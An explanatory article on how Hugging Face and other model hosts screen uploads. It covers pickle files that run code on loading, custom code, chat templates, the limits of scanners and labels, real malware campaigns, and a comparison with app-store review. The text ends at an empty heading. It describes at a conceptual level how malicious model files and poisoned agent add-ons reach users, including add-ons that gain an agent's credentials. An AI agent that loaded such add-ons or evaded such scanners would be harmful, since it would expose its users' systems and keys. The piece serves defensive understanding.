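# Security screening on Hugging Face and other model and code hosts: what is checked and what is not

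## What a model repository holds and how opening a file can run code

A model host is a website where people publish and download artificial intelligence models, along with related datasets and code. Hugging Face is the best known. Kaggle Models, ModelScope and PyTorch Hub are similar, and GitHub, which hosts software of all kinds, also holds many models. On most of these sites, anyone can open an account and publish within minutes. Other people then load the files on their own machines, which may also hold passwords or private documents, or be connected to an employer's network.

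Most model hosts publish uploads before checking them, whereas app stores check software before release. The hosts scan some uploads automatically, label what the scans find, and remove items after someone reports them. How much this protects users depends heavily on the type of file, because some model files hold only numbers while others can run a program when a user opens them.

### The files in a repository

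Every project on Hugging Face has a repository, a folder of files with a history of recorded changes, called commits. The owner can add a commit at any time, and a user who loads a model by name gets the newest version unless they ask for an older one. The files they download may therefore differ from those that passed an earlier scan.

The weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, take up most of the space in a model repository. A large language model has billions of them, and the files run to many gigabytes. A configuration file, a page or so of text, gives the model's dimensions and the name of its design. Language models also need a tokenizer, which cuts text into short pieces and gives each piece a number, since the network computes only with numbers. A README page, which Hugging Face calls a "model card", describes what the model is for, who trained it and under what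 licence others may use it. IlSoftware.it's *NVIDIA acquista Hugging Face?*, an Italian article about the company, also lists evaluation results among the usual contents. Some repositories contain Python files too, which matter a great deal for security.

Hugging Face also hosts datasets and Spaces, each in its own repository. A dataset is a collection of text, images, recordings or other material for training and testing models. A Space is a small web app, often a model demo. Its code runs on Hugging Face's servers, so a malicious Space threatens visitors much as any malicious website would, whereas a malicious model file runs code on the computer of the person who loads it.

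### Saving and loading

While a program trains a model, the model exists as objects in memory. Saving the model writes those objects to a file, and loading the file rebuilds them, perhaps on someone else's computer.

If the code for the model's design is already on the user's machine, a model file needs to contain only weights. Otherwise the file must also describe the computation, either with a plain description (such as a list of layers and their settings) or by storing Python objects. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares the saving methods of five popular machine-learning frameworks, the software libraries in which people build and train models. Ten of the methods can restore a more or less complete model. Six of those ten allow arbitrary code to run by design. The other four restrict what loading may do, but such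 restrictions can fail. In frameworks that advertise secure loading of complete models, the researchers found several previously unknown flaws that let an attacker run code.

People keep returning to the riskier methods because they are convenient. XGBoost, a library for models built from decision trees, can save a model as a text file with no executable code. But that file leaves out some of the settings needed for further training, and the library's documentation recommends pickle when those settings are needed.

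### Why opening a pickle file can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. Scikit-learn and PyTorch have long relied on it to save models, and PyTorch files with endings such as .pt, .pth and .bin usually contain a pickle. Digregorio and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of Python developers in which 67% reported using scikit-learn and 60% PyTorch, the highest figures among five frameworks.

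A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out one after another to rebuild a saved object. For the saved list [1, 2], the instructions are roughly to make an empty list, take the number 1, take the number 2, add both to the list, and stop.

Many objects are harder to rebuild, because programmers define new kinds of object and rebuilding one often means calling a function that sets it up. The pickle format therefore has an instruction that looks up a function by name and another that calls it. The author of a new kind of object can specify, in a method named `__reduce__`, which function to call and what input to give it. The format does not require that function to rebuild anything. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) identifies this method as the way a model file can become an attack.

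A harmless pickle file shows the mechanism. Its instructions, in plain words, are:

1. Look up `print`, the Python function that writes text on the screen.
2. Take the word "hello".
3. Pack the word up as input for a function.
4. Call the function with that input.
5. Stop.

Anyone who opens this file sees "hello", even though they only asked Python to open it, because opening the file means carrying out the list. A pickle file can also call Python functions that delete files, start other programs or connect to other computers, in the same way it calls `print`.

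The call happens during loading, so inspecting the loaded object afterwards is too late. A working model is also weak evidence that the file was safe, because one unwanted call can sit among thousands of ordinary instructions in a file that otherwise loads normally.

Dropping the call instruction would break ordinary models, because PyTorch rebuilds each block of weights by calling a function. PyTorch instead offers a restricted way of loading, through a setting called `weights_only`. According to Digregorio and colleagues, the loader then accepts only blocks of numbers and simple values and refuses to fetch other functions. This is an allowlist, which forbids everything not explicitly permitted. With the setting on, the file no longer restores a whole model, so the user has to get the code for the model's design from somewhere else.

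### Other formats

**Safetensors.** Hugging Face developed this format to replace pickle for storing weights. A safetensors file holds arrays of numbers and a short description of their names, types and shapes, and it has no place for executable code. It also doesn't contain the model's design, which must come from an installed library or from Python files in the repository.

**GGUF** is a file format that llama.cpp and similar programs use to run language models on personal computers. One file holds the weights, settings, tokenizer and usually a chat template, so a user can download it and start talking to the model. The format stores no Python objects, but the chat template is a small program.

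Keras is a library for building neural networks. Its current format is a compressed archive containing a text description of the model, and most models need only that description. Keras also allows "Lambda" layers, which wrap Python written by the model's author, and a saved Lambda layer can contain compiled Python code. Safe mode, which is on by default, blocks these layers when a model is loaded. Digregorio and colleagues obtained the first official vulnerability records for flaws in safe mode.

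**TensorFlow SavedModel.** TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, can save a model as a SavedModel, a folder containing the weights and a graph, which records the operations the model performs and their order. A SavedModel can be dangerous even if it contains no Python, because some of TensorFlow's own operations can access files and networks. Digregorio and colleagues classify the format as allowing arbitrary code execution by design.

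**ONNX.** The Open Neural Network Exchange format lets people move models between frameworks. It too stores a graph, but the graph can use only a limited set of predefined mathematical operators, and conversion discards the original Python objects. This limits what a file can do and prevents some models from being converted.

Any of these files, even one with no executable part, can do harm if it is malformed in a way that triggers a bug in the program that reads it. Opening a picture or a PDF from a stranger carries the same risk. Pickle is different because it needs no bug: running code when a file is opened is how the format works.

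### Custom code

A repository can contain code even if its weights file does not. Older neural networks consisted of standard layers that a configuration file could describe in full, but newer ones often have parts that no installed library contains yet. Siddiq and colleagues give the example of a research team with a new way of encoding word positions. Unless the team publishes its Python code with the weights, every user has to write that part themselves. Python files like these are called custom code. Hugging Face's transformers library, which most people use to load language models from the site, downloads these files and runs them when it loads the model if the user allows it, usually through the `trust_remote_code` setting.

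Their example is DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese language model. Its repository contains a Python file that defines the model's configuration, and a user who loads the model with the setting on runs that file, perhaps without having looked at it. The code has the same permissions as any other program the user starts. PyTorch Hub similarly loads models from GitHub by running a script that the project's owner writes.

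Siddiq and colleagues describe three ways harmful code could reach a user by this route. An attacker can copy a legitimate model, alter the code and publish the result under another account as an improved version. They can also steal a trusted publisher's login and change the original. Or they can tamper with the model between the host and the user, for instance in a company's stored copy, where a scan on the host would not find the change.

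### Chat templates

A chat template converts a conversation into the single run of text that a language model takes as input, adding markers that show where each turn begins and whose it is. Different models learned different markers in training, so each model comes with its own template, stored in the repository's tokenizer files or inside the GGUF file. The template is a program, usually written in Jinja, a small language with loops and conditions, and it runs whenever the user sends a message. Software that handles templates properly runs them in a restricted mode, cut off from the rest of the machine, but a program that omits the restriction or implements it incorrectly may let a template run other code.

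### Static scanning and runtime analysis

Static scanning means inspecting a file without running it. For the pickle that prints "hello", a static scanner would read the list of instructions, find the one that looks up `print`, and check that name against its rules. The rules may form a denylist, which blocks the functions it names and allows all others, or an allowlist, which allows only the functions it names. Static scanning is fast and takes little enough computation to apply to every upload, and it does not give dangerous code a chance to run. It can fail if the rules lack the right entry, or if the scanner parses a damaged or unusual file differently from Python and misses instructions that Python will carry out.

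Runtime analysis opens the file in an isolated machine and records which programs start, which files change, and which network addresses the machine contacts. The analyst would see the word "hello" appear without knowing in advance how the file produced it. This method takes more time and computing power per file. It also shows only what the file did during that run, and malicious code can wait for a certain date or for signs that it is on a real user's computer.

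A label that reads "safe" therefore means that a particular method, with the rules or test conditions of that day, found nothing.

### The size and ownership of Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models on 28 October 2026. IlSoftware.it put the total at a little over 2.26 million at the end of 2025. Published counts for the rest of the site differ. IT之家's *Hugging Face 开源生态报告* (2026), a Chinese news item on the company's autumn report, gives 1 million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, gives more than 500,000 datasets, 1 million applications and more than 18 million users. The lower figures may be older.

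Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion, in a deal announced on 3 September 2026. The sale has not closed. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the purchase still needed clearance from regulators. The US Justice Department has asked whether it would give Nvidia a basic distribution point for AI, according to unnamed sources in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the platform would stay open to every model builder and every brand of chip. He listed safety among the things Nvidia could help improve, but gave no detail on how the site would screen uploads.

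Whoever owns it will face the same volume of new repositories. IT之家 puts the number at about 2 million for the first ten months of 2026, or roughly 6,600 a day, not counting new commits to old repositories.

People hold three views on how a host should handle these uploads. Some want the host to publish files at once, scan them as they arrive, label what it finds and remove what people report. Others want each upload to pass checks before release, as an app does before it reaches a store. A third group would remove executable code from model files altogether, so that scanners have much less to check.

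## Publishing at once, then scanning and labelling

Hugging Face publishes files before scanning them, then shows the results as labels beside the files. Several other model hosts document no scanning.

### The hosts' case

Hugging Face treats open sharing as the purpose of the site. In the introduction to its documentation, it argues that no single company, however large, will "solve AI", and that the field moves forward when people share knowledge and resources. Huang made an economic version of the argument when he announced Nvidia's purchase, writing that open models let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced AI without training every model from scratch. By his count, more than 200,000 companies use the platform. Nvidia sells the chips that many of them need, so it gains from wide distribution. The argument still has force whatever Nvidia's motives, because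 a student with no reputation can publish a model on the same terms as a large company, whereas a host that approved each upload would have to decide whose to review first.

Volume is the other common argument. Cisco put the rate in 2025 at one new model every seven seconds, or about 12,000 a day. The site's 2026 figures imply only 6,600 new repositories a day, perhaps because the two counts differ in how they include private or deleted repositories. Siddiq and colleagues consider manual review impractical at this scale. Even at the lower rate, spending ten minutes on each new repository would take 1,100 hours a day, or about 140 people working eight-hour shifts with no days off. Ten minutes is enough to read a short Python file but not to judge a pickle with thousands of instructions, and the reviewers would have no time left to check new commits to old repositories.

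People cannot read everything that is uploaded, but a host could still wait for its own scanners to finish before publishing a file. The malware scan on Hugging Face takes a few minutes at most, and few publishers would mind if the site kept each upload private for that long.

False alarms are a reason to label flagged files rather than block them. JFrog (2025), a software security company, examined the models that Hugging Face marked "unsafe" because of pickle scanning and judged more than 96% of them harmless. More than 28,000 models carried the milder label "suspicious", among them a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month. JFrog published these figures to promote its own scanner, which may have biased them. But even if the true share of false alarms were much lower, blocking every flagged file would make many working models unavailable, while a warning lets people keep using them.

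The approach therefore depends on users reading the labels and acting on them. In *2024 Security Feature Highlights* (2024), Hugging Face says its security features "empower users to protect themselves and their assets". In *Pickle Scanning*, the company says more bluntly that the scan is not foolproof and that users are responsible for checking whether a file is safe. That is a fair demand on a machine-learning engineer who chooses models for a living, but a harder one for someone who wants to try a chatbot at home.

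### ClamAV and the missing badge

Suppose a student publishes a model that sorts emails by topic. Her repository holds a PyTorch weights file in pickle format, a configuration file, a tokenizer, a README and a Python file with custom code. She accidentally left the key to her cloud storage account in the Python file. Anyone can download the repository as soon as she makes it public, before the scans have finished.

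ClamAV, a free antivirus program from Cisco, reads every file in the repository. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, each commit triggers a scan. ClamAV mainly compares files with signatures, which describe malware that analysts have seen before. It could therefore recognise a known Windows virus in the student's folder even if the virus had nothing to do with machine learning.

For several years ClamAV could not detect pickle exploits, because a pickle can call a dangerous function without containing a known virus. In August 2025 Cisco added detection of code risks in common model files such as .pt and .pkl, and its Foundation AI team agreed to scan every public file on Hugging Face with the updated program. Cisco says the new check takes milliseconds per file. Julien Chaumond, Hugging Face's chief technology officer, welcomed the updated program as a single tool against both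 ordinary malware and threats specific to AI models. In July 2026, Hugging Face's page on pickle scanning still warned that ClamAV does not cover pickle exploits and still described safetensors as an experiment.

A private model gets the older virus check but may not get the newer one for model files. In 2024, Hugging Face wrote that its own scans cover all repositories and all commits, which includes private ones. Cisco's announcement mentions only public files.

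After the scan, each file gets an "ok" or "infected" badge. If any file is unsafe, the repository shows a warning. The site advises the owner to remove the file, and the repository then appears as safe again. But the removal is a new commit, so the old file stays in the history, and someone who asks for the earlier version by name can still get it unless the owner also rewrites the history.

Hugging Face says a file may have no badge because it is being scanned, it is waiting in the queue, or the scan failed. "Queued" means only that no scanner has finished with the file. Since a scan takes a few minutes at most, a badge that is still missing after an hour or two probably indicates an error. Without a scan result, a visitor knows no more about the file than if the site had no scanner, and the same is true of someone who downloads the student's model in its first minute.

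Signatures work best against malware that stays the same. Early in 2026 the security company Bitdefender found attackers using a Hugging Face dataset repository to distribute malicious Android apps. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Android RAT Uses Hugging Face to Host Malware*, they built a new version about every 15 minutes, each slightly different so that it wouldn't match earlier copies. When Bitdefender looked, the repository was about 29 days old and had more than 6,000 commits, each of which should have triggered a scan. The published account doesn't establish whether ClamAV missed the apps or flagged them without effect. Hugging Face removed the datasets only after Bitdefender contacted it.

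### Pickle scanning

A second scan reads only pickle files. It uses Picklescan, a static scanner that Hugging Face built with Microsoft, according to JFrog. Picklescan collects the names of the functions a file would fetch, which Hugging Face calls "imports". The site displays these names next to the file and highlights any that look suspicious.

The student's weights file would probably show a few PyTorch functions that rebuild blocks of numbers. A malicious file might show the same ones plus a function that doesn't belong in a model, such as one that starts other programs.

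Displaying the import names helps even when the site highlights none of them, because a visitor who knows Python can notice an odd one. Most people who download models probably cannot, so they depend on the highlighting, which relies on lists of safe and unsafe imports that the company says it maintains "in a best-effort manner". The company does not audit Python packages, and it asks people to email it about imports it has misjudged.

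The scan also relies mostly on function names. JFrog points out that some functions can be harmless or harmful depending on how the file uses them. Flagging every such function raises many false alarms, while ignoring them lets some attacks through.

Hugging Face's page suggests an allowlist as an alternative. Publishers would list the imports that a kind of model needs, and the site would flag any file with others. A denylist lets through dangerous functions that nobody has thought of, whereas an allowlist flags harmless new functions until someone adds them. For a site that wants people to publish unusual models without asking first, these false alarms would be a daily nuisance, though missing a dangerous function is a rare and much more serious error.

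The pickle scan belongs to the company's own set of scans, so it covers private repositories as well as public ones.

### Leaked passwords and keys

The student's forgotten key endangers her rather than the people who download her model. Hugging Face scans for such keys with TruffleHog, an open-source program that searches files for passwords, access keys and other credentials. According to Hugging Face (2024), the scan covers every new or changed file each time someone uploads to a repository, public or private.

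When TruffleHog finds a string that looks like a key, it tries the key with the service that issued it and counts it as "verified" if it works. The owner gets an email only about verified keys and can turn these emails off. According to Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning*, an unverified key may still be live, because the test can fail for unrelated reasons such as a network error.

Only the owner receives the email, and the documentation mentions no warning to visitors or block on the upload. Meanwhile, the key remains in a public file. The student needs to cancel it with the cloud company, because deleting it from the file would leave a copy in the history and would not affect copies others have already downloaded.

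Evidence from datasets suggests that emails leave much of the problem in place. Truffle Security, the company behind TruffleHog, searched all 187 million files in Hugging Face's public datasets. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reports 221,303 different working credentials in 6,003 datasets. Besides careless owners, there are at least two possible explanations. The host scans new and changed files, so it may never have scanned datasets from before 2024. Many datasets also consist of text collected from the web, so the uploader may get an email about a stranger's key, which they cannot cancel.

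### Guardian, JFrog and VirusTotal

Three outside companies add their own results to those of Hugging Face.

Protect AI, a machine-learning security company, has scanned models on Hugging Face with its product Guardian since October 2024. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on Guardian, the product checks for attacks in pickle, Keras and other formats, but only in public repositories. Its rules come partly from Protect AI's own researchers and partly from huntr, a bounty programme that pays outsiders to report new weaknesses. According to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*, the programme brought in more than 200 reports on model files in roughly its first six months, and the company worked them into the scans on Hugging Face. A new rule can therefore protect users soon after someone discovers a weakness, if that person reports it.

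By April 2025, Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories. It had flagged 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, according to a Hugging Face report cited by Digregorio and colleagues. Those models make up less than 4% of the repositories. The issues are alerts rather than confirmed attacks, and the many false alarms that JFrog found among the site's "unsafe" labels suggest that most of the 51,700 models were harmless.

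JFrog joined in March 2025 with a scanner meant to reduce those alarms. According to JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, it first looks for models that run code while loading, then analyses that code to decide whether it is malicious. The analysis includes decompiling, which turns compiled code back into something close to what the programmer wrote. The scanner analyses the code before judging the model because code in model weights "is not always malicious", as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog puts it.

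JFrog scans pickle files from several libraries, Keras, SavedModel, GGUF and ONNX files, and configuration files. It also looks for code that runs when a model answers a question, which matters for GGUF because the danger there comes after loading. Visitors see the verdict on Hugging Face and can read an explanation on JFrog's site, including the reasons for dismissing an alarm. JFrog writes that it scans all models on Hugging Face, but does not say whether that includes private ones.

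VirusTotal, a service that checks files against many antivirus engines, was added last. Since October 2025 its results have appeared on the pages of model files, datasets and related files, and each detection links to VirusTotal's public report. VirusTotal (2025) says this lets people see risks before they download. It has also been adding tools that specialise in model formats, and an AI feature that explains what a piece of code does. The announcement does not specify whether the service covers private repositories. In July 2026, Hugging Face's documentation had separate pages on Guardian and JFrog but none on VirusTotal.

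### How far a label reaches

Hugging Face's documentation describes badges, notices and emails for bad scan results, but no block on downloads. If a scanner finds something dangerous in the student's weights file, visitors see a warning but can still download the file.

The warning is also easy to miss. *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), from Trail of Bits, describes it as a small tag beside the file, for people who browse the site. Trail of Bits is a security company that makes its own scanner. Many users never open the page. A program that loads a model by name fetches the files directly, and the programmer may have copied that name from a tutorial. In the Android case, the malicious app on the victim's phone followed a link straight to the file on Hugging Face, so victims would not have seen a warning on the repository page.

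Companies can use the labels to block downloads. Cloudsmith sells a service that stores software packages for businesses, and its *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks* gives an example of a rule that refuses any Hugging Face model unless its scan is complete and the result is "SAFE". The rule also blocks models that haven't been scanned, which is sensible for an office network and stricter than anything Hugging Face does for its visitors. JFrog and Cisco also sell products that stop employees from downloading models with a bad result. Some safe models will be blocked by mistake, so somebody at the company has to handle requests for exceptions. People downloading models at home don't have these blocks or staff to manage them.

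People may also misread the labels they do see. Hugging Face marks a model "Safe" if the scanners find no problem, and Digregorio and colleagues found in a survey of practitioners that such security wording strongly shapes how safe people feel. JFrog, by contrast, worries that people stop taking the word "suspicious" seriously when tens of thousands of ordinary models carry it. Both could happen at once, and either would weaken a system that leaves the decision to the user.

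Other reassuring marks have nothing to do with the contents of files. Hugging Face gives some organisations a badge that confirms their identity, and it marks a commit "Verified" when the author has signed it with a cryptographic key. Hugging Face acknowledges that a signature guarantees where a file came from, not that it is safe. Signatures are still worth checking, because a file from a publisher you trust is more likely to be safe than one from a stranger.

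### Which check reads which file

The table lists the checks that Hugging Face and its partners document. ClamAV appears in nearly every row because it reads every file in a repository.

| Upload | Checks that read it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle files | ClamAV with Cisco's additions, Picklescan, Guardian, JFrog, VirusTotal | Each check depends on its rules, and false alarms are common |
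| Keras and SavedModel | ClamAV, Guardian (Keras), JFrog (both), VirusTotal | Hugging Face does not list the other formats that Guardian reads |
| Safetensors | ClamAV, VirusTotal | The format holds no code, and these checks do not test how the model behaves |
| GGUF | ClamAV, JFrog, VirusTotal | The danger may appear only when the model is in use |
| Python files | ClamAV, TruffleHog | The model scanners mostly ignore them |
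| Datasets | ClamAV, TruffleHog, VirusTotal | New variants of malware can avoid a signature |
| Spaces | ClamAV, TruffleHog | Both read files and do not watch the running app |
| Passwords and keys in any file | TruffleHog | Only the owner hears about them |

The first row is crowded because researchers worried about attacks through pickle files first, and each new partner started with them. The row for Python files has few entries, although a Python file can do anything that a malicious pickle can. Siddiq and colleagues note that ClamAV, Picklescan and similar tools mainly look for attacks inside saved model files, not in the accompanying code. In the student's repository, the weights file gets five checks for malicious code and the Python file gets one, which looks for known malware. Hugging Face displays the same banner on all models that need custom code, whether or not the code is malicious.

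File scanning can also miss a harmful Space, because a web page can do harm without containing a harmful file. At the end of November 2026, JFrog's researchers found 3,501 Spaces that advertised cheats and automation tools for games such as Roblox. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that 175 accounts created all of these pages on a single day. The Spaces led visitors to a GitHub repository and then to an outside website, which tricked them into installing a program that steals passwords. The malware was on the outside website, so scanning the files in the Spaces would not have found it. A host could look for thousands of similar pages appearing within a day, but that means monitoring accounts rather than files. Hugging Face disabled the pages after JFrog reported them.

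Hugging Face now offers Storage Buckets, where files can change without a commit history. The company's malware page ties each scan to a commit and doesn't mention buckets, so it is unclear whether or how files there are scanned.

### What has changed since July 2026

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion into the company's own servers, not its users' computers. The intrusion began when those servers processed a malicious dataset. The company found no tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces.

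One response is Nightwatch, a service that Hugging Face's head of product, Jeff Boudier, discussed in early December 2026. According to Clubic's *Après l'attaque par des agents IA, Hugging Face a lancé un redoutable*, it watches how a business's employees use their accounts and raises an alert when something looks wrong, for example if a private dataset becomes public from an address in Singapore minutes after the same account logged in from Paris. Only enterprise customers can buy it, at extra cost. It protects them from stolen accounts, one way a bad file can enter a trusted repository, but it does not screen uploads from the public.

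An older change in the documentation may matter more to ordinary users. In March 2025 Hugging Face wrote that it scanned files at each commit and whenever someone visited a repository's page. By July 2026 the documentation no longer mentioned scans on visits. If commits are now the only trigger, a file last changed in 2023 still has its 2023 verdict, even though ClamAV can now read model files. Hugging Face may rescan old files without announcing it, and Protect AI and JFrog scanned the existing models when they joined. But visitors can't tell from the documentation how old the check behind an "ok" badge is.

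### Other hosts

Few other hosts do as much as Hugging Face. Siddiq and colleagues compared the documented protections of five platforms as of October 2025 and found that only Hugging Face had automated scanning. Digregorio and colleagues found the same in a partly different set of platforms that included Kaggle Models and Keras Hub.

| Host | Documented checks on uploads | Other protection |
|---|---|---|
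| Hugging Face | Automated scans after each upload | File badges, notices on repositories, warnings about custom code |
| ModelScope | None | Warning about custom code after download |
| OpenCSG | No scanning; optional moderation of content | Community guidelines |
| OpenMMLab | Maintainers review each contribution | A small, curated collection |
| PyTorch Hub | None | A prompt that asks whether to trust the repository |
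| Kaggle Models, with TensorFlow Hub | None | Isolated notebooks on Kaggle's own servers |
| Keras Hub | None | A standard format for all models |

"None" here means that Siddiq and colleagues found no public description of a check. They chose to report only what they could find in documents or observe, so a host might still scan uploads without saying so. The effect on users is similar, because they can't act on a scan whose results aren't published.

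The protections in the last column are not equally useful. Kaggle's notebooks run on its own servers, away from the user's files, which contains the damage if someone opens a malicious model there but doesn't protect a person who downloads the model to a laptop. Keras Hub relies on the Keras format and its safe mode, in which Digregorio and colleagues found several flaws. The PyTorch Hub prompt appears when the user is about to load and run the code, whereas Hugging Face's file badges are on a web page that the user may never visit. But the prompt contains no finding about the particular repository, and most people have no means of knowing how to answer it.

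OpenMMLab, a collection of models mainly for computer vision, is the only one of these hosts where people check every contribution before accepting it. When Siddiq and colleagues counted, it had 16 repositories, while ModelScope had 68,736, OpenCSG had 192,556 and Hugging Face had about 2.1 million. So volume explains why large hosts do not review by hand, as they argue. It explains much less about ModelScope and OpenCSG, which are a small fraction of Hugging Face's size and could run the same free, open-source programs, ClamAV, Picklescan and TruffleHog.

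PyTorch Hub loads models from GitHub, and Digregorio and colleagues found that it does no scanning or integrity checks of its own. Publishing on GitHub is also quick. According to TechRadar, the attackers in the game-cheat campaign created more than 1,500 repositories there in 11 hours, and their accounts gave one another about 340,000 stars, which many developers use to judge a project's popularity. GitHub had already removed around 500 repositories from an earlier wave, and the attackers seem to have expected this and prepared the next batch in advance.

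Labels and removals also don't carry over when someone copies a file to another host. In 2024 OpenCSG introduced a feature that can import thousands of repositories from other sites, but it has no documented scanner of its own. The same problem affects the model library of Ollama, a program for running language models on personal computers. In November 2026 a researcher found five malicious GGUF models on Hugging Face, which disabled them. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a copy of one was still available from Ollama when the news came out. One file in one news report is too little to judge Ollama's screening in general, but anyone who downloaded that copy would have had no sign that Hugging Face had disabled the original.

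## Reviewing uploads before release, as app stores do

Google Play and Apple's App Store release a new app only after it passes their checks. The stores also know who the developer is, and the phone limits what an installed app can do. An AI host could copy the checks on its own, but much of the rest depends on control over the phone, and no AI host controls the computers where people open its files.

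### The steps an app goes through

If the student with the email sorter turns it into a phone app, she first has to open a developer account. Apple charges $99 a year and Google charges $25 once, and both check her identity. In its account of 2025, Google argues that "a real, accountable identity behind every app" stops people from using anonymity to do harm repeatedly. A banned developer can still come back with a stolen identity, but that takes more work than making up a new email address.

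She then signs the app with a cryptographic key. If anyone alters the file afterwards, the signature no longer matches and the phone does not install it. Android also installs an update only if it is signed with the same key as the installed version, so a stranger cannot replace her app with his own.

The stores then analyze the app automatically. Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes. Apple's software looks for malicious patterns, similarity to other apps and suspicious changes in updates, and passes its findings to human reviewers. A reviewer can try the app and compare what it does with the developer's description. For example, they would question why an email sorter asks for the user's location. In 2025, Google stopped more than 255,000 apps from getting excessive access to sensitive data.

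Phone apps run in a sandbox, which prevents them from reading other apps' data. The operating system also blocks an app from using the camera, contacts or photos unless the user grants permission. A malicious app that gets past review can therefore do only what the sandbox and the user's permissions allow, unless it also exploits a flaw in the operating system.

Google rechecks apps in its store after release, and Play Protect, the malware scanner built into Android, checks apps on the phone itself, wherever they came from. In 2025, Play Protect identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play.

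The stores can also act on copies people have already installed. In March 2011 Google remotely deleted apps carrying the DroidDream malware from users' phones, and Play Protect can now disable or remove a harmful app. Apple can stop an app from opening. In one month in spring 2026 it blocked 2.9 million attempts to install or launch apps distributed illicitly outside its store and the marketplaces it approves.

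### Figures for 2025, and malware that passed

Apple reviewed more than 9.1 million submissions in 2025 and rejected over 2 million, or more than one in five, according to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). The rejections included 1.2 million new apps and nearly 800,000 updates. Apple also closed 193,000 developer accounts over fraud concerns and rejected 138,000 applications for new ones. Google blocked 1.75 million apps that broke its policies and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts. It does not publish the number of apps it reviewed, so outsiders can't calculate its rejection rate.

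Most of these rejections probably had little to do with malware. Apple says it rejected 443,000 submissions for violating privacy rules and 371,000 for being spam, copying other apps or misleading users. Both companies have a commercial reason to publish large totals, since the safety of their stores is one of their main arguments for keeping control over what people install. Neither reports how many malicious apps got through, which readers would need to know to judge how well the review works.

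Some malicious apps pass review. In February 2025 the security company Kaspersky reported malware, which it named SparkCat, in apps on both Apple's App Store and Google Play. The apps searched users' photos for screenshots of the recovery phrases that give access to cryptocurrency wallets. The infected apps on Google Play had been downloaded more than 242,000 times. Some apps asked for access to photos when the user opened a chat with customer support, so the request would have looked ordinary to a reviewer too. The sandbox limited the damage, because the apps could search photos but not other apps' data.

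Developers can also change an app after approval. In 2025 Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as ordinary games or tools, such as puzzles or calculators, and later changed to commit financial fraud.

### Notarisation and developer verification

Mac users can install programs from any website, so Apple cannot rely on its store to check them. Since 2020 it has expected developers who distribute Mac software outside the store to have it notarised. The developer signs the program with a certificate tied to a paid Apple account and uploads it to Apple. An automated service scans it for malicious content and signing errors, usually within minutes, and issues a ticket if it finds none. When a user first opens the program, the Mac blocks it if it has no ticket, although the user can override this in the settings. No person reviews the program, and Apple does not judge whether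 it is useful or well made.

Notarisation is the closest precedent for a model host, because it is a quick automatic check on a file that people will get from somewhere else. But it depends on the Mac checking for the ticket. Python does not check for one when it opens a pickle file, so a host that adopted the same check could not stop anyone from opening an unchecked copy from another site.

Review before release can also miss malware, as any scan can. In August 2020 the Mac security researcher Patrick Wardle described a version of Shlayer, a common family of Mac adware, that Apple had notarised. Apple revoked the certificates, which stopped Macs from opening the program, but within days the same campaign was distributing new notarised copies.

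Android's developer verification checks the developer's identity but not the app itself. Google (2025) compared it to an airport ID check, which is separate from the bag search. Since 30 September 2026 it has applied in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand to apps from seven stores, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store. Google had planned to cover every app installed in those countries from that date. According to Help Net Security's *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (2026), the requirement will extend to all countries from January 2027 and, over several months, to every source of apps. Developers have registered millions of apps, which make up more than 99% of installs.

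There are two main exceptions. Students and hobbyists can share apps on up to 50 devices without paying a fee or providing a government identity document. Google raised this limit from the 20 reported in *Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026). Experienced users can also install unregistered apps after turning on a hidden setting, passing checks meant to detect whether someone is pressuring them, and waiting 24 hours (*Google Rolling Out Android Sideloading Restrictions Globally In January 2027*). The delay is required because telephone scammers often rush their victims into installing something.

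A model host could borrow the idea of limiting a model's reach instead of its publication. It would let anyone publish at once and ask for proof of identity only when a model passed a certain number of downloads.

### The case for doing the same on AI hosts

The main argument for reviewing uploads before release is that a warning after publication comes too late for the first people who open a malicious pickle file. *SkillGate* (2026), a study of malicious add-ons for AI agents, calls screening before installation "the natural point of defense". An add-on stays on the machine and the agent keeps loading it, so blocking its installation prevents every later use.

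Ian Ahl, a researcher at the security company Permiso, argues that more is at stake on these marketplaces than on app stores. In remarks quoted by The Hacker News, he says that browser extensions run in a sandbox with some isolation, whereas an agent has all the privileges its user grants it. He says a malicious agent add-on may compromise every system for which the agent holds a password or key, while a malicious extension compromises one system.

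In the first large attack on ClawHub, the add-on market for the AI agent OpenClaw, researchers traced at least 1,184 malicious add-ons to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) argues that the campaign was easy because publishers needed only an account more than a week old and no such marketplace tied uploads to verified identities. As a result, nothing distinguished the twelve accounts from honest newcomers. A fee or an identity check would probably not stop a determined criminal, but it would make twelve accounts harder to get and much harder to replace.

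These arguments are about agent add-ons, but they apply about equally well to pickle files and custom code. They apply much less to safetensors files, which contain no code to review.

### Volume, openness and the missing sandbox

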